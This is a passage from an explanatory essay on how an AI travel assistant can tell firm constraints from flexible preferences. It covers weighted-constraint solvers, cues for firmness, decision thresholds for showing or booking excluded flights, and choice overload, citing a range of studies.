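Conversely, small penalties can add up to a prohibition. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of weighted constraints with a finite maximum, *m*, in which any total of *m* or more is forbidden. The toulbar2 solver's documentation, *CFN format (.cfn suffix)*, gives an example with a limit of 10, so every total of 10 or more counts as infinite. If the limit for the flights were 600, the program would reject A, because its fare and stop penalty total exactly 600, even though A breaks no hard constraint.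 This could suit a traveller who can tolerate one or two nuisances but would rather stay home than face five, provided that the traveller, not the programmer, chose the limit.

A finite limit is safe when the designer knows the highest total that an acceptable solution can reach. toulbar2's documentation gives the example of a chess puzzle in which *N* queens must share an *N*-by-*N* board without attacking one another. Each square costs at most *N*, so the queens cost at most *N*² in total, and a forbidden arrangement costs *N*² + 1, or 17 on a four-by-four board. An assistant could calculate a similar limit for the flights it has found, but it would have to recalculate it whenever a more expensive fare appeared.

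Bistarelli and Rossi also note that combining levels in a semiring can only make them worse, so two things that a person likes can't add up to something they like even more. Extensions of the framework allow good features to compensate for bad ones, but this makes it harder to protect a firm constraint. Rossi's 2006 list of open issues included bad features that nothing can compensate for.

### Can an infinite weight be revised?

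One could represent the decision against Airline X by setting *w* at infinity. An important advantage is that no discount can then lead the program to choose D. The program never weighs the fare against the decision, much as Ferrero's account of settled matters requires.

However, an infinite total also erases all other information about D. The program can't distinguish D from C, or from an Airline X flight with two stops that costs $900. If a storm grounds every other airline, all the remaining flights have infinite totals, so the program reports that there is no solution and can't identify the least bad flight.

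The loss also matters if the traveller changes their mind. Suppose Airline X stops losing bags and the traveller drops the rule. D should then cost $350. If the program kept only the total, it has to find the *x* for which

∞ + *x* = ∞

and every cost satisfies this equation. Cooper and colleagues define a form of subtraction that picks the largest solution, so D still costs infinity. Bistarelli and Gadducci, in *Enhancing constraints manipulation in semiring-based formalisms*, define a form of division that picks the smallest, so D appears to be free. Both operations help solvers move costs between constraints without changing the problem, and neither was meant for changes of mind. But no operation could recover the $350 from the total alone.

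The simplest remedy is to store each constraint separately, delete the rule about Airline X and add up the costs again. Bistarelli and Rossi describe programming languages with a "retract" command that removes a constraint in this way. The decision can then be revised because the constraints are stored in a list, and the infinite weight does not help with this.

A lexicographic pair works better. Its first number is 1 if the flight is with Airline X and 0 otherwise, and its second is the flight's cost in dollars, excluding *w*. A is (0, 600), B is (0, 560) and D is (1, 350), while C remains forbidden. The program compares the first numbers before the second, so D ranks below A and B whatever its fare, but the pair still records its $350 cost. If the traveller drops the rule, D becomes (0, 350) and ranks first. If only Airline X is flying, the program can still prefer D to the $900 flight.

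This last advantage is also a risk. When nothing else is available, a program using the pair picks D, whereas a program with a hard constraint reports that there is no solution, which gives the traveller a chance to decide. In one request from Goel and colleagues, the top wish was "the one thing we will not trade". They counted it as the highest-ranked preference, but ASTOR made it a hard constraint. The two readings give different answers only when no option satisfies the wish. The words "will not trade" could come from someone travelling to a funeral, who would probably want the seat on Airline X, or from someone planning a weekend away, who might prefer to stay at home.

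Neither infinity nor the pair shows why price is irrelevant, so an allergy and the decision against Airline X would be written the same way. If the traveller were choosing from scratch, *w* might be only $150, which would bring D's total to $500 and make it the best flight. Using $150 now would treat the decision as still open, but using infinity would falsely imply that the traveller could never have accepted Airline X at any fare.

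An assistant can avoid both errors by storing the $150 and, separately, a note that the matter is settled. While the note stands, the assistant leaves D out of the comparison. If the traveller reopens the question, the assistant can use the $150, or ask for a new figure if the reasons have changed. The note should also include what would justify raising the subject, such as a better record with luggage. A solver can follow these instructions once someone has written them down, but it can't infer from the fares whether the traveller has settled the question or what would reopen it.

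## How can an assistant tell which constraints are firm?

An assistant can look for evidence of firmness in the labels people give their constraints, the words they use and their past choices. Labels are the most direct evidence. Lee and colleagues' planning tool, U-Define, gives users separate boxes for hard and soft rules and checks each kind differently.

For a hard rule, a language model translates the user's sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and then back into English so that the user can catch mistakes. Another model drafts three plans. A program called a model checker goes through each plan step by step and lists the hard rules the plan breaks. For soft rules, a language model rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating. The check on hard rules is strict, but it depends on an accurate translation. One participant's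 rule required giving the cook a snack during the cooking, but the translated version allowed the snack at any time.

Twelve people used the tool to plan a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions: one with both boxes, one with only the hard box, one with only the soft box, and one with neither. The table compares the three reduced versions with the full one.

| Version | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds of fixing constraints |
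|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules only | lower | lower | fewer |
| Soft rules only | no significant difference | no significant difference | more |
| Neither | lower | lower | more |

With only hard rules, each check took about three minutes, so participants settled the main points of the plan and then changed little. The wait may partly explain the low ratings. With only soft rules, they experimented more but had to look for violations themselves. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so the similar ratings don't show that soft rules are enough.

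Nine participants liked how reliably the tool kept to their hard rules, but its failures were very disappointing. Six were more frustrated when the tool misread a hard rule or overlooked a violation than when it missed a soft one. One called a single hard rule that the tool kept missing "a deal breaker". An assistant that lets the traveller mark the Friday deadline as hard and then books C has made a worse mistake than one that ignores a preference.

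The labels also changed for reasons that had little to do with firmness. Five participants moved preferences into the hard box after seeing plans that didn't satisfy those preferences. Suppose the wedding traveller writes "ideally nonstop", gets three itineraries with a change of planes, and moves the wish into the hard box. They may be as willing to change planes as before, but no longer trust the assistant to pay attention to the wish. If the assistant takes the new label literally, it will report that no flight qualifies.

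Lee and colleagues also asked six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grants accountant, to plan a task from their own work. The professionals relied mostly on hard rules and often left the soft box empty. All six struggled to enter everything that mattered, because they followed many of their rules on "autopilot" and couldn't list them on request. The tool also lacked background knowledge. For example, it treated "one year" as twelve months when a university administrator meant a nine-month academic year. Most of the professionals suggested templates for recurring rules.

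A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a constraint is flexible. People may leave out their firmest constraints because they never think of breaking them. The wedding traveller wouldn't think to write "no connections in countries I need a visa for", but would be stuck at the airport if the assistant booked such a connection.

### Reading firmness from words

Most people don't label their wishes as firm or flexible, so an assistant usually has to infer this from ordinary sentences. In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for buying cinema tickets. It treats a preference as hard if the user says something like "must", "only" or "need", and as soft if they say "prefer", "ideally" or "want". Unclear cases count as soft. The chatbot hides options that break a hard preference, with a button to bring them back, and uses soft preferences to sort or highlight the rest.

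In a study with 33 students, participants had fewer unmet hard preferences with the chatbot than with an ordinary one, though they weren't significantly more likely to complete the task correctly. The researchers had assigned the preferences and worded them to match the convention, as in "I need a G or PG-rated movie". The study is therefore better evidence that acting on correct labels helps than that a chatbot can infer those labels from wording. Lee, Abbas and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the chatbot classified preferences, and its screen layout also differed from the ordinary chatbot's, which may explain some of the improvement.

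People use these words loosely. Someone who says "I need a window seat" may happily take an aisle seat to get home an hour earlier. "I've given them up" contains none of the listed words, so it would probably count as soft under this convention, as it would under Goel and colleagues' convention.

Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, tested whether a language model can work out from a conversation which constraint someone would most readily give up. This is closer to the traveller's problem. Each of the 122 test queries asks for a car with a fixed make, body style, transmission and driven wheels, then adds two or four further constraints, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy. Kurmaz chose these further constraints so that no car in the catalogue met all of them, and gave each a random weight. The correct response is to drop the constraint with the lowest weight. GPT-5 turned the weights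 into a short first-person description of an imaginary buyer, and a language model then played the buyer and answered questions about each constraint.

If the traveller insists on a nonstop flight, the wedding trip is a query of this type. Dropping the nonstop requirement leads to A, the budget to B, the arrival time to C, and the rule about Airline X to D. A program that only minimizes changes has no basis for choosing among the four, since each option drops one constraint.

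Kurmaz compared three ways to infer the weights. In the turn-by-turn method, the model gives each constraint a weight from 0 to 1 as soon as the buyer has answered the question about it. In the whole-dialogue method, it reads the full conversation and then divides a total weight of 1 among the constraints. In the pairwise method, it decides which of two constraints matters more, repeats this for every pair, and ranks the constraints by their number of wins. (It compares each pair twice, in both orders, in case it tends to favour whichever comes first.)

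Say the traveller first tells the assistant "I'd like to keep it under $500" and later adds "I'd pay quite a bit to avoid changing planes". The turn-by-turn method scores the budget before it reaches the second remark. The whole-dialogue method can account for how the second remark weakens the first, but it also has more text to misread.

Kurmaz trained a model called Qwen3-8B on 80% of the queries and tested it on the rest.

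| Method after training | Dropped the right constraint | Also recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | 52% | 48% |
| Whole dialogue | 56% | 36% |

The highest figures, 56% and 48%, measure different things. Dropping a constraint usually leaves several cars, and the right one scores best on the buyer's hidden weights. The turn-by-turn method was better at finding that car. The test set had only about 25 queries, so the difference between 52% and 56% is one query.

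Kurmaz tested the pairwise method only on untrained models. On queries with four constraints, where dropping any one would turn up a car, a random guess picks the right constraint 25% of the time. The untrained Qwen3-8B picked the right one 55% of the time with the turn-by-turn method, 40% with the whole-dialogue method and 12.5% with the pairwise method. Part of the problem was that the model missed constraints during the conversation. In 30% of these queries, the pairwise version found a car without dropping any constraint, which should have been impossible.

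These models have 8 or 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to what an assistant could do today. The lack of real users is a more lasting limitation. Kurmaz told GPT-5 to make each buyer's flexibility clear, and one buyer says of the fuel type, "I'm extremely flexible there". Real users are rarely that clear. In about a third of the queries, only one constraint made any difference when dropped, and it was always the one with the lowest weight. A program could therefore find the answer in those queries by trial and error, without understanding the buyer.

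The task also assumes that the model must drop a constraint. A model that always drops the constraint with the lowest weight will drop one even when all of them are firm. If the traveller has exactly $500, has promised to be there on Friday, has given up Airline X and can't change planes because of an injury, the right response is that no flight works.

### Learning from past choices

An assistant can estimate a trade-off rate from someone's choices when the options differ in price and one other feature. Suppose the traveller has paid $40 and $70 extra for nonstop flights but turned one down at $150 extra. If they choose consistently, avoiding a change of planes is worth between $70 and $150 to them. Someone with a cutoff instead keeps refusing as the compensation grows. A person who passes over Airline X when it is $20, $130 and $200 cheaper may have a rule against it, or may dislike it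 enough to give up more than $200 in savings. No finite list of refusals can rule out an even larger dislike.

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of inference, mainly for robots. Inverse reinforcement learning works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Inverse constraint learning assumes that the goal is known and works out which constraint the person is obeying, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate goals and constraints together. They assume that people usually, but not always, pick what they value most, so that the probability of a permitted choice is

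*e*^*R* ÷ *Z*

where *R* is the value of that choice to the person and *Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over all permitted choices. A forbidden choice has probability zero. Ruling out an option that nobody chose makes *Z* smaller, which raises the probability of the choices people did make. The rise is large only if the unused option was attractive.

The same formula works for flights. Take the total costs from the previous section ($600 for A, $560 for B and $350 for D before any penalty for Airline X), and let *R* be minus the cost divided by 100. A traveller with no objection to Airline X would choose B only 10% of the time, because D is so much cheaper. With Airline X banned, they would choose B 60% of the time, which is about six times as often. But if Airline X's only flight cost $900 in total, a ban would raise the probability of B only from 59% to 60%. Avoiding an airline is therefore strong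 evidence of a ban only when the airline offered a good flight.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated walkers crossing a grid of grass, rock, water and plain squares. Some walkers liked grass and others liked rock, but none could enter the water. The researchers gave the method 20 paths but did not specify which type of walker had made each one. Over 50 runs, it found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, but about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were actually open squares that no walker had visited.

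The method would cause several problems for an assistant. It can treat a square as forbidden only if nobody has ever entered it, so one flight with Airline X to reach a dying parent would hide the traveller's rule. It looks for constraints that everyone shares, such as walls, while the traveller's rule is personal. It also can't represent a constraint that people usually respect but sometimes break. Whoever sets it up has to choose how much evidence a ban requires, and Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will treat squares that people merely disliked as forbidden.

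The amount of data is also a problem. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately. A person can repeat a task for a robot all afternoon, but a traveller who flies four times a year makes only four choices in that time, often with different prices and purposes.

Language models can use general knowledge to interpret a short record, but they still have difficulty doing so. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, gave models three demonstrations of someone doing household tasks, followed by a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple". The model had to infer the person's relevant habit, for example washing fruit before eating it. The researchers counted how many changes it would take to turn the model's plan into the correct one. For tasks about where things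 go and how to handle them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans needed an average of 8.7 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 4.3 when it first wrote down the habit it had inferred, and 0.2 when the researchers told it the habit.

The model could clearly follow a known preference. Writing down the guessed preference helped, and would also give a user something to correct, such as "You avoid Airline X because of lost bags". But the benchmark doesn't test how strictly people keep to their habits. Someone who always washes fruit might eat it unwashed when the tap is broken, or might not eat it at all.

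### When the assistant's own filter hides the evidence

A traveller's bookings can't show whether they would have chosen a flight that the assistant hid. If the assistant has removed Airline X from every search for two years, the bookings will contain no Airline X flights, whatever the traveller thinks of the airline now. An assistant that treats those bookings as evidence will become more confident in a rule that it has been enforcing itself. Similarly, if it hides every fare above $500, the booking history will seem to confirm a strict $500 budget.

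A small calculation shows why. Suppose a traveller who says "I've given them up" about Airline X has either made a settled decision or would pay about $100 to avoid the airline. Before looking at past choices, the assistant puts the chance of a settled decision at 60%. It also assumes that when Airline X's flight is $130 cheaper than a similar one, a traveller with a settled decision picks the other flight 95% of the time, while one with the $100 dislike does so 30% of the time.

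On a trip last autumn, after giving up the airline, the traveller saw such an offer and picked the other flight. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a settled decision becomes

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.57 ÷ 0.69 = 0.83

The table shows how other histories would have changed the estimate.

| What happened last autumn | Chance of this with a settled decision | Chance of this with a dislike | New probability of a settled decision |
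|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the Airline X flight and chose another | 95% | 30% | 83% |
| Saw the Airline X flight and booked it | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| Chose another flight because the assistant hid Airline X | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When the assistant hides Airline X, the traveller books another airline whether or not the constraint is firm, so the estimate stays at 60% even after a hundred trips. Only a booking with Airline X would count strongly against the filter, and the filter prevents it. The assistant has to get evidence in other ways, such as asking the traveller, using choices they made before the filter existed, or sometimes showing options it would normally hide.

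The result depends heavily on which other explanation is compared with a settled decision. If the other explanation is a dislike worth $300, the traveller might pass over a $130 saving 90% of the time. Choosing another flight would then raise the probability of a settled decision only from 60% to 61%. A few choices can distinguish a firm decision from a mild dislike, but not from a strong one. Even the 10% in the second row should be interpreted cautiously, because people sometimes break resolutions they still endorse and would want help keeping.

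### Comparing the cues

Besides the traveller's choices, an assistant may learn why the traveller set a constraint, whether it involves a promise, and whether anyone could undo the damage from breaking it. The table compares these cues with the constraint's wording and past exceptions to it.

| Cue | Why it may indicate firmness | How it can mislead | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | It shows where the constraint comes from and what would change it. | People may give only part of the reason. | Sun and colleagues report that travel agents ask about it, but don't compare it with other questions. |
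| Promise to someone | Another person has a claim on the outcome. | The other person may not mind. | U-Define, *MAESTRO* and *AWARE-US* don't test it. |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can repeat a missed rehearsal. | Mistakes about flexible wishes can be irreversible too. | Lee, Abbas and colleagues recommend considering it but don't test it. |
| Wording | "Must" usually expresses more than "ideally". | People say "need" loosely, and a settled decision may use neither word. | *MAESTRO* used assigned preferences, and *AWARE-US* used simulated buyers. |
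| Past exceptions | Breaking a rule for a small benefit suggests flexibility. | An exception in an emergency can leave the rule intact. | Shah and colleagues' method, tested on simulated paths, treats any exception as proof that there is no ban. |

Wording is the cue researchers have tested most directly, probably because sentences with "must" and "prefer" are easy to produce. It is also the cue that real users control least carefully. A promise is more informative, if the assistant can find one. For example, "I told my sister I'd be there on Friday" is a good reason to exclude option C, even though it contains no word like "must".

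Irreversibility mainly indicates how bad a mistake would be. A non-refundable ticket doesn't make the traveller's wish for a nonstop flight any firmer, but it gives the assistant more reason to check before buying. Lee, Abbas and colleagues suggest that an assistant should act on its own only when the user can easily undo the step. Past bookings, however, can make a flexible constraint firm. Sun and colleagues found that a booked flight or hotel becomes a fixed point for planning the rest of a trip, and that travel agents mark paid items in the itinerary. If the traveller has already paid for a hotel room near the rehearsal on Friday night, choosing C would waste that money as well as break the promise.

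Past exceptions are most useful when the assistant knows what the person got in return, because some people break a limit only for a very large benefit. If someone who avoids Airline X flies with it to save $15 on an ordinary weekend, that is evidence that the rule is weak or has lapsed. Taking the last available seat to reach a funeral is almost no evidence of either. Lee, Abbas and colleagues suggest that assistants could learn people's priorities from the compromises they make when preferences conflict. They couldn't explore this in their study because they assigned the participants' preferences.

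### Why ask for the reason?

If an assistant can't tell from these cues, it could ask, "Why $500?" The answer would probably be more useful than a rating of the limit's importance from 1 to 10. Two travellers might both answer 9, one because they have exactly $500 on their card and the other because they hate overpaying. The first can't buy B, while the second might gladly pay $530 to avoid changing planes. Asking why might also reveal that the traveller had only one-stop flights in mind when they set the limit.

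Someone who has decided not to fly Airline X and someone who strongly dislikes it could both rate avoiding it as a 9, so the rating would barely change the assistant's estimate of whether the constraint is firm. An answer such as "I kept going back for the cheap fares and regretting it" is much more likely to come from someone who has made a resolution. The assistant can also use that answer to judge which changes at the airline would be worth mentioning later.

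The travel agents whom Sun and colleagues interviewed send clients forms asking what they want, but clients often ignore the forms or leave them incomplete. One agent therefore asks new clients about their most memorable trip. When a couple described a remarkable dinner in Paris, she concluded that food should be a priority on the next trip. Another asks clients who like hiking whether they mean paved paths or dirt trails in the mountains.

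Sun and colleagues' travellers also show how much a short label can leave out. Two of them were returning to cities they already knew, but one wanted to revisit old haunts and the other wanted to avoid them, so a list of familiar places would have suited only the first. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants rejected one because a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever been to, and the noise would scare her child. An assistant that knew only that "child-friendly" was very important to her might have kept it on the list.

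This is evidence that experienced professionals find such questions useful, but it isn't a controlled test. The researchers recruited the agents partly for their good online reviews and didn't check whether asking for reasons led to better trips than asking for importance ratings.

People also can't always answer a direct question about what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and material. Participants could answer immediately or request examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They gave a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any answer that wasn't blank as a preference, so it doesn't show whether people would have stuck to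 these new preferences in a shop.

This kind of help would be useful for some of the wedding traveller's constraints. Someone who has never changed planes at a large airport may not know how they feel about a 40-minute connection until the assistant explains how far apart the gates are. But an example is risky when the constraint is a resolution, because showing D could tempt the traveller to break it.

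The assistant can avoid this by asking about the airline as soon as the traveller mentions having given it up, before searching for fares. Asking "Is there anything about them I should keep an eye on?" invites the reason without suggesting that the traveller should reconsider.

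## When is it better to show an excluded option than to hide it?

Even after reading the cues carefully, an assistant will usually be unsure whether the wedding traveller's decision about Airline X is firm. It can hide D, show it, or book it without asking, and any of these could be a mistake. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how Horvitz dealt with the same three choices at Microsoft in the 1990s. Horvitz's program, LookOut, scanned a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz derived the two cut-offs by comparing the expected value of each action, and the same method works for excluded flights.

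### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *q* be the probability that the traveller would, on later reflection, endorse waiving the constraint for D, and let *G* be their gain if so. Showing D costs *c* in attention whatever they decide. If the constraint is firm, showing D also does some extra harm, *h*, because it annoys the traveller or tempts them. If hiding D counts as zero, the average value of showing it is

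*qG* − (1 − *q*)*h* − *c*

which is positive when

*q* > (*c* + *h*) ÷ (*G* + *h*)

Booking D without asking saves the traveller's attention but does a larger harm, *H*, if the constraint is firm. Its average value is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*, so booking beats showing when

1 − *q* < *c* ÷ (*H* − *h*)

This last condition doesn't depend on *G*, because a traveller who would endorse the exception gets D either way. A bigger saving is therefore no reason to skip the question.

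In the weighted calculation, D had a total cost of $350 before any penalty for Airline X, and the best alternative, B, had a total of $560, so *G* is $210. Suppose that reading about D takes $5 worth of attention, that seeing it does $15 of harm if the decision is firm, and that an unwanted ticket does $500 of harm, counting the fare and the trouble of replacing it. The assistant should then show D if *q* is above 20 ÷ 225, or about 8.9%. It should book D without asking only if *q* is above 480 ÷ 485, or about 99.0%.

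The figures for attention and harm are only illustrations. The table shows how the thresholds move when they change.

| Case | *G* | *h* | *H* | Show if *q* is above | Book unasked if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, as above | $210 | $15 | $500 | 8.9% | 99.0% |
| D, given up to resist cheap fares | $210 | $100 | $500 | 34% | 98.8% |
| D, with free cancellation | $210 | $15 | $40 | 8.9% | 80% |
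| B, with a cap that may be flexible | $70 | $1 | $500 | 8.5% | 99.0% |

If the traveller gave up Airline X to resist cheap fares, seeing one does much more harm, and the threshold for showing D almost quadruples. The threshold for booking falls slightly, but this isn't a reason to book, because a wrong booking would probably also do this traveller more harm, so *H* should rise along with *h*. B offers a third of D's gain but has a similar threshold, because mentioning a flight that is $30 over budget does almost no harm.

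Free cancellation makes acting without asking much easier to justify. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that also depends on reversibility. An agent may act on an assumption if the context settles it, the user confirms it, or the agent discloses it while the user can still undo the action. Booking a refundable seat on D and immediately telling the traveller might meet this standard. But the disclosure would tempt someone who is trying to resist cheap fares, and resisting would now mean giving up a ticket they already held.

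In the earlier example of last autumn's trip, the traveller passed over an Airline X flight that was $130 cheaper. The assistant then estimated an 83% chance of a settled decision and a 17% chance of a mere dislike worth about $100, so *q* is roughly 17%. A traveller with that dislike would gain only $110 from D, which raises the threshold for showing it to 20 ÷ 125, or 16%. Because *q* is just above the threshold, the assistant should show D. If *h* were $100, the threshold would be 50% and the assistant should hide D. Here, learning whether cheap fares tempt the traveller would help the assistant more than refining its estimate of *q*.

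If the traveller had booked Airline X last autumn, *q* would be about 90%. That is still well short of 99%, so the assistant should ask before booking the airline again.

### Where the rule breaks down

A very low fare can still justify reopening a resolution under this rule. If D cost $50 instead of $350, *G* would be $510 and, with *h* at $100, the threshold would fall from 34% to 17%. But cheap fares are what this traveller is trying to resist, and $50 is more tempting than $350, so *h* should rise as well. If *h* grows in proportion to *G*, the threshold never falls below 32%, however cheap the flight. The assistant also has to estimate *q* from the reasons for the decision and any news that bears on them, and not from the discount, which is already counted in *G*.

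The rule's inputs are easy to get wrong when people accept options they later regret. Suppose a traveller with a firm constraint has a 17% chance of giving in and booking D if they see it, and that this would do the same $500 of harm as a mistaken booking. The expected harm from giving in is $85. Adding the $15 of annoyance is one way to get an *h* of $100.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer a model of such choices. Each option has an enrichment value, *u*, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value, *v*, which is its immediate appeal. People pick the option with the highest

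λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*

where λ is the weight they give to enrichment. Suppose λ is 0.5, A has an enrichment value of 6 and a temptation value of 4, and D has values of 3 and 9. D scores 6 and A scores 5, so the traveller picks D even though A is better for them. By showing D, the assistant has crowded out the better flight.

Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If the weight is 0.8 a week after the trip, A scores 5.6 and D scores 4.2. An assistant that asks for the traveller's opinion at that point will learn more than one that counts the booking as a success. The researchers tested their method on simulated users and film ratings, so their results don't show how often travellers give in to cheap fares.

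The assistant should update *q* each time it shows an excluded option. Suppose *q* starts at 10%, just high enough to justify showing D when *h* is $15, and a traveller who would endorse the exception has an 80% chance of accepting D the first time they see it. If the traveller declines, *q* falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92), so the assistant should not show D again. If it instead reset *q* to 10% for every search, it would bring up Airline X every time.

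Dollar values don't suit every constraint. C would break a promise, so *H* has to include the harm to the sister, who has no control over the traveller's settings. With a severe allergy, *q* is close to zero, so the assistant will hide the option without anyone having to put a price on the reaction.

### How many exceptions fit on a list?

The rule applies to one excluded option at a time, but a search may exclude hundreds. A list with ten exceptions that each pass the test could still be worse than a list with two, because each exception takes attention away from the others.

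Choice overload is the harm that extra options can do, such as making people less satisfied or leading them to put off choosing. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) combined 99 results from earlier research, with 7,202 participants. Large assortments were more likely to cause overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. After allowing for these factors, the paper found a significant overall effect, contrary to earlier meta-analytic research. People who use an assistant to save effort are therefore among those most at risk from a long list.

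*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment that varied how many products an online retailer recommended to 1.6 million consumers. As the number grew, people first became more likely to buy something from the set and then less likely. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) attributes part of the decline to people being discouraged from starting a search. UCLA Anderson Review also mentions anticipated regret, which can make people delay a choice or abandon it.

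The researchers advised retailers to test different set sizes to find the most profitable one. That size may not be best for customers, since some may be better off buying nothing. But an assistant's user has usually already decided to buy a ticket, so they are probably worse off if the list makes them give up.

Leaving the comparison to an AI agent doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents that shopped for consumers tended to choose worse when they received more search results. The decline was smallest for GPT-4o, but consumer welfare still fell by 4.3% when it started with 100 results instead of 3. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had to choose from. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better.

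*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) analyses list length and request detail together. Explaining exactly what one wants takes effort, but so does reading recommendations, and a few extra options can make up for what the request left out. A traveller who typed four conditions in ten seconds may therefore benefit from seeing one or two excluded options, while one who has explained every condition may not need any.

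### The mistake that nobody reports

Travellers can complain only about the flights they see. Even if over-filtering costs travellers more in total, under-filtering will produce nearly all the complaints.

Computer scientists study this kind of one-sided feedback as the apple tasting problem. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a packing plant where a worker judges apples by appearance. The worker can check an apple only by tasting it, but nobody can sell a tasted apple. A worker who tastes only the apples that look bad will never discover that a good-looking kind is rotten inside.

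Grant and Leslie analyse a solution called Thompson sampling. Before each apple, the worker randomly picks a theory about which apples are rotten, favouring theories that fit the evidence so far, and acts as if it were true. Early on, many theories are plausible, so the worker tastes some apples that look fine. As evidence accumulates, the theories converge and the worker wastes fewer apples. The total loss, compared with someone who knew the right theory from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples, so four times as many apples lead to only about twice the loss.

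Showing an excluded flight is like biting into an apple to find out whether it's rotten, except that a booking doesn't show whether the traveller will endorse it later. The assistant also has fewer chances to use what it learns than a worker who sorts thousands of apples. If someone takes only four trips a year, the benefits of the assistant's experiments may not outweigh their drawbacks.

Without such checks, a filter's operator can be badly wrong about its accuracy. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) gives an example from fraud detection, where a company that blocks a suspicious application never learns whether the applicant was honest. In this example, the operator believes that the system wrongly flags 5% of honest cases, but the true rate is much higher because later versions of the system learn from past blocks as if all had been correct.

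Checking only the options a filter lets through doesn't solve this. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI system that labelled job postings as remote or not. Of the postings it labelled remote, 95% were, but it missed 55% of all remote postings. An assistant could similarly produce shortlists full of suitable flights while hiding most of the flights its user would have liked.

### Ways to show an excluded option

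An assistant can put near misses in a short list below the main results and label each one with the limit it breaks. Below A, the traveller might see "B: $530, nonstop, $30 over your limit". The label reminds them of the limit they set, and they can ignore the list if that limit is firm.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) reports a similar test of a search tool for student housing. One version showed the six homes that best matched a student's stated preferences. The other showed three of these and three suggestions, homes that would become attractive if the student had another preference. A student who had asked only for low rent might see the cheapest room and also a more expensive studio five minutes from the university.

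Forty students used both versions, some starting with one and some with the other. They then went through all 100 homes to find the one they liked best. The table shows how many had already chosen that home with the tool.

| Order | After the first version | After the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then plain version | 72% | 67% |

Searching twice doesn't explain the improvement in the first row, because the students in the second row also searched twice and did no better the second time. Both versions showed six homes, so the suggestions helped without making the list longer.

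Students also stated more preferences when they saw suggestions, an average of 5.8 compared with 4.8. The suggestions seem to have worked partly by reminding students of wishes they hadn't mentioned. This only indirectly supports showing a list of near misses, because a forgotten wish is different from a stated limit that someone might waive. The homes students chose with suggestions cost about 7% more on average. Viappiani and colleagues treat the higher rent as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for a home they like better. But an assistant that was good at upselling could produce the same increase.

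B belongs in a list of near misses. If the traveller is trying to resist cheap fares, though, the assistant should leave out flights like D, because a note saying "You've given up this airline" doesn't make a $350 fare less tempting.

When an exception seems worth showing, one mention is usually enough, because a refusal lowers *q*. A change in the reasons for the constraint can justify another mention, but a new fare alone can't. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission has condemned repeated prompts that wear people down, and gives the example of websites that offer only "accept" and "remind me later". LookOut, by contrast, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user ignored its question.

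Users can also give standing permission for certain exceptions. "Go up to $50 over if it saves me a change of planes" admits B but leaves in place the rules that exclude C and D. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of language models, similarly accepts a relaxation only if it is the cheapest of a set of permitted changes. Standing permission such as "If it's nonstop and under $550, just book it" is the most realistic way to reach the 99% that an assistant needs before booking without asking, because it removes most of the doubt.

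LookOut let users set the two probability thresholds, though Horvitz doesn't report whether they set them well. Most people would probably find it easier to give a permission about flights than to set a threshold of 8.9%. They can forbid things the same way, for example by saying "Never show me Airline X's fares, but tell me if they stop losing bags."

These remedies reveal little about the flights that stay hidden, so the assistant needs an occasional audit. Random checks are inefficient because, as *Who Is the Regression About?* explains, wrongly rejected options make up only a few percent of a very large set. If the traveller would have welcomed 3% of the hidden flights, a random sample of 20 would contain none 54% of the time. The sample would need 99 flights to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and hardly anyone would read that many.

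The assistant could instead pick flights that break one limit by a small margin. This should find more mistakes for the same effort, though the traveller couldn't use the result to estimate how many mistakes there were overall. The assistant could also review the rules with the traveller by asking, "Last year, your $500 limit removed 40 nonstop flights under $550. Do you want to keep it?"

### When the provider profits from the exception

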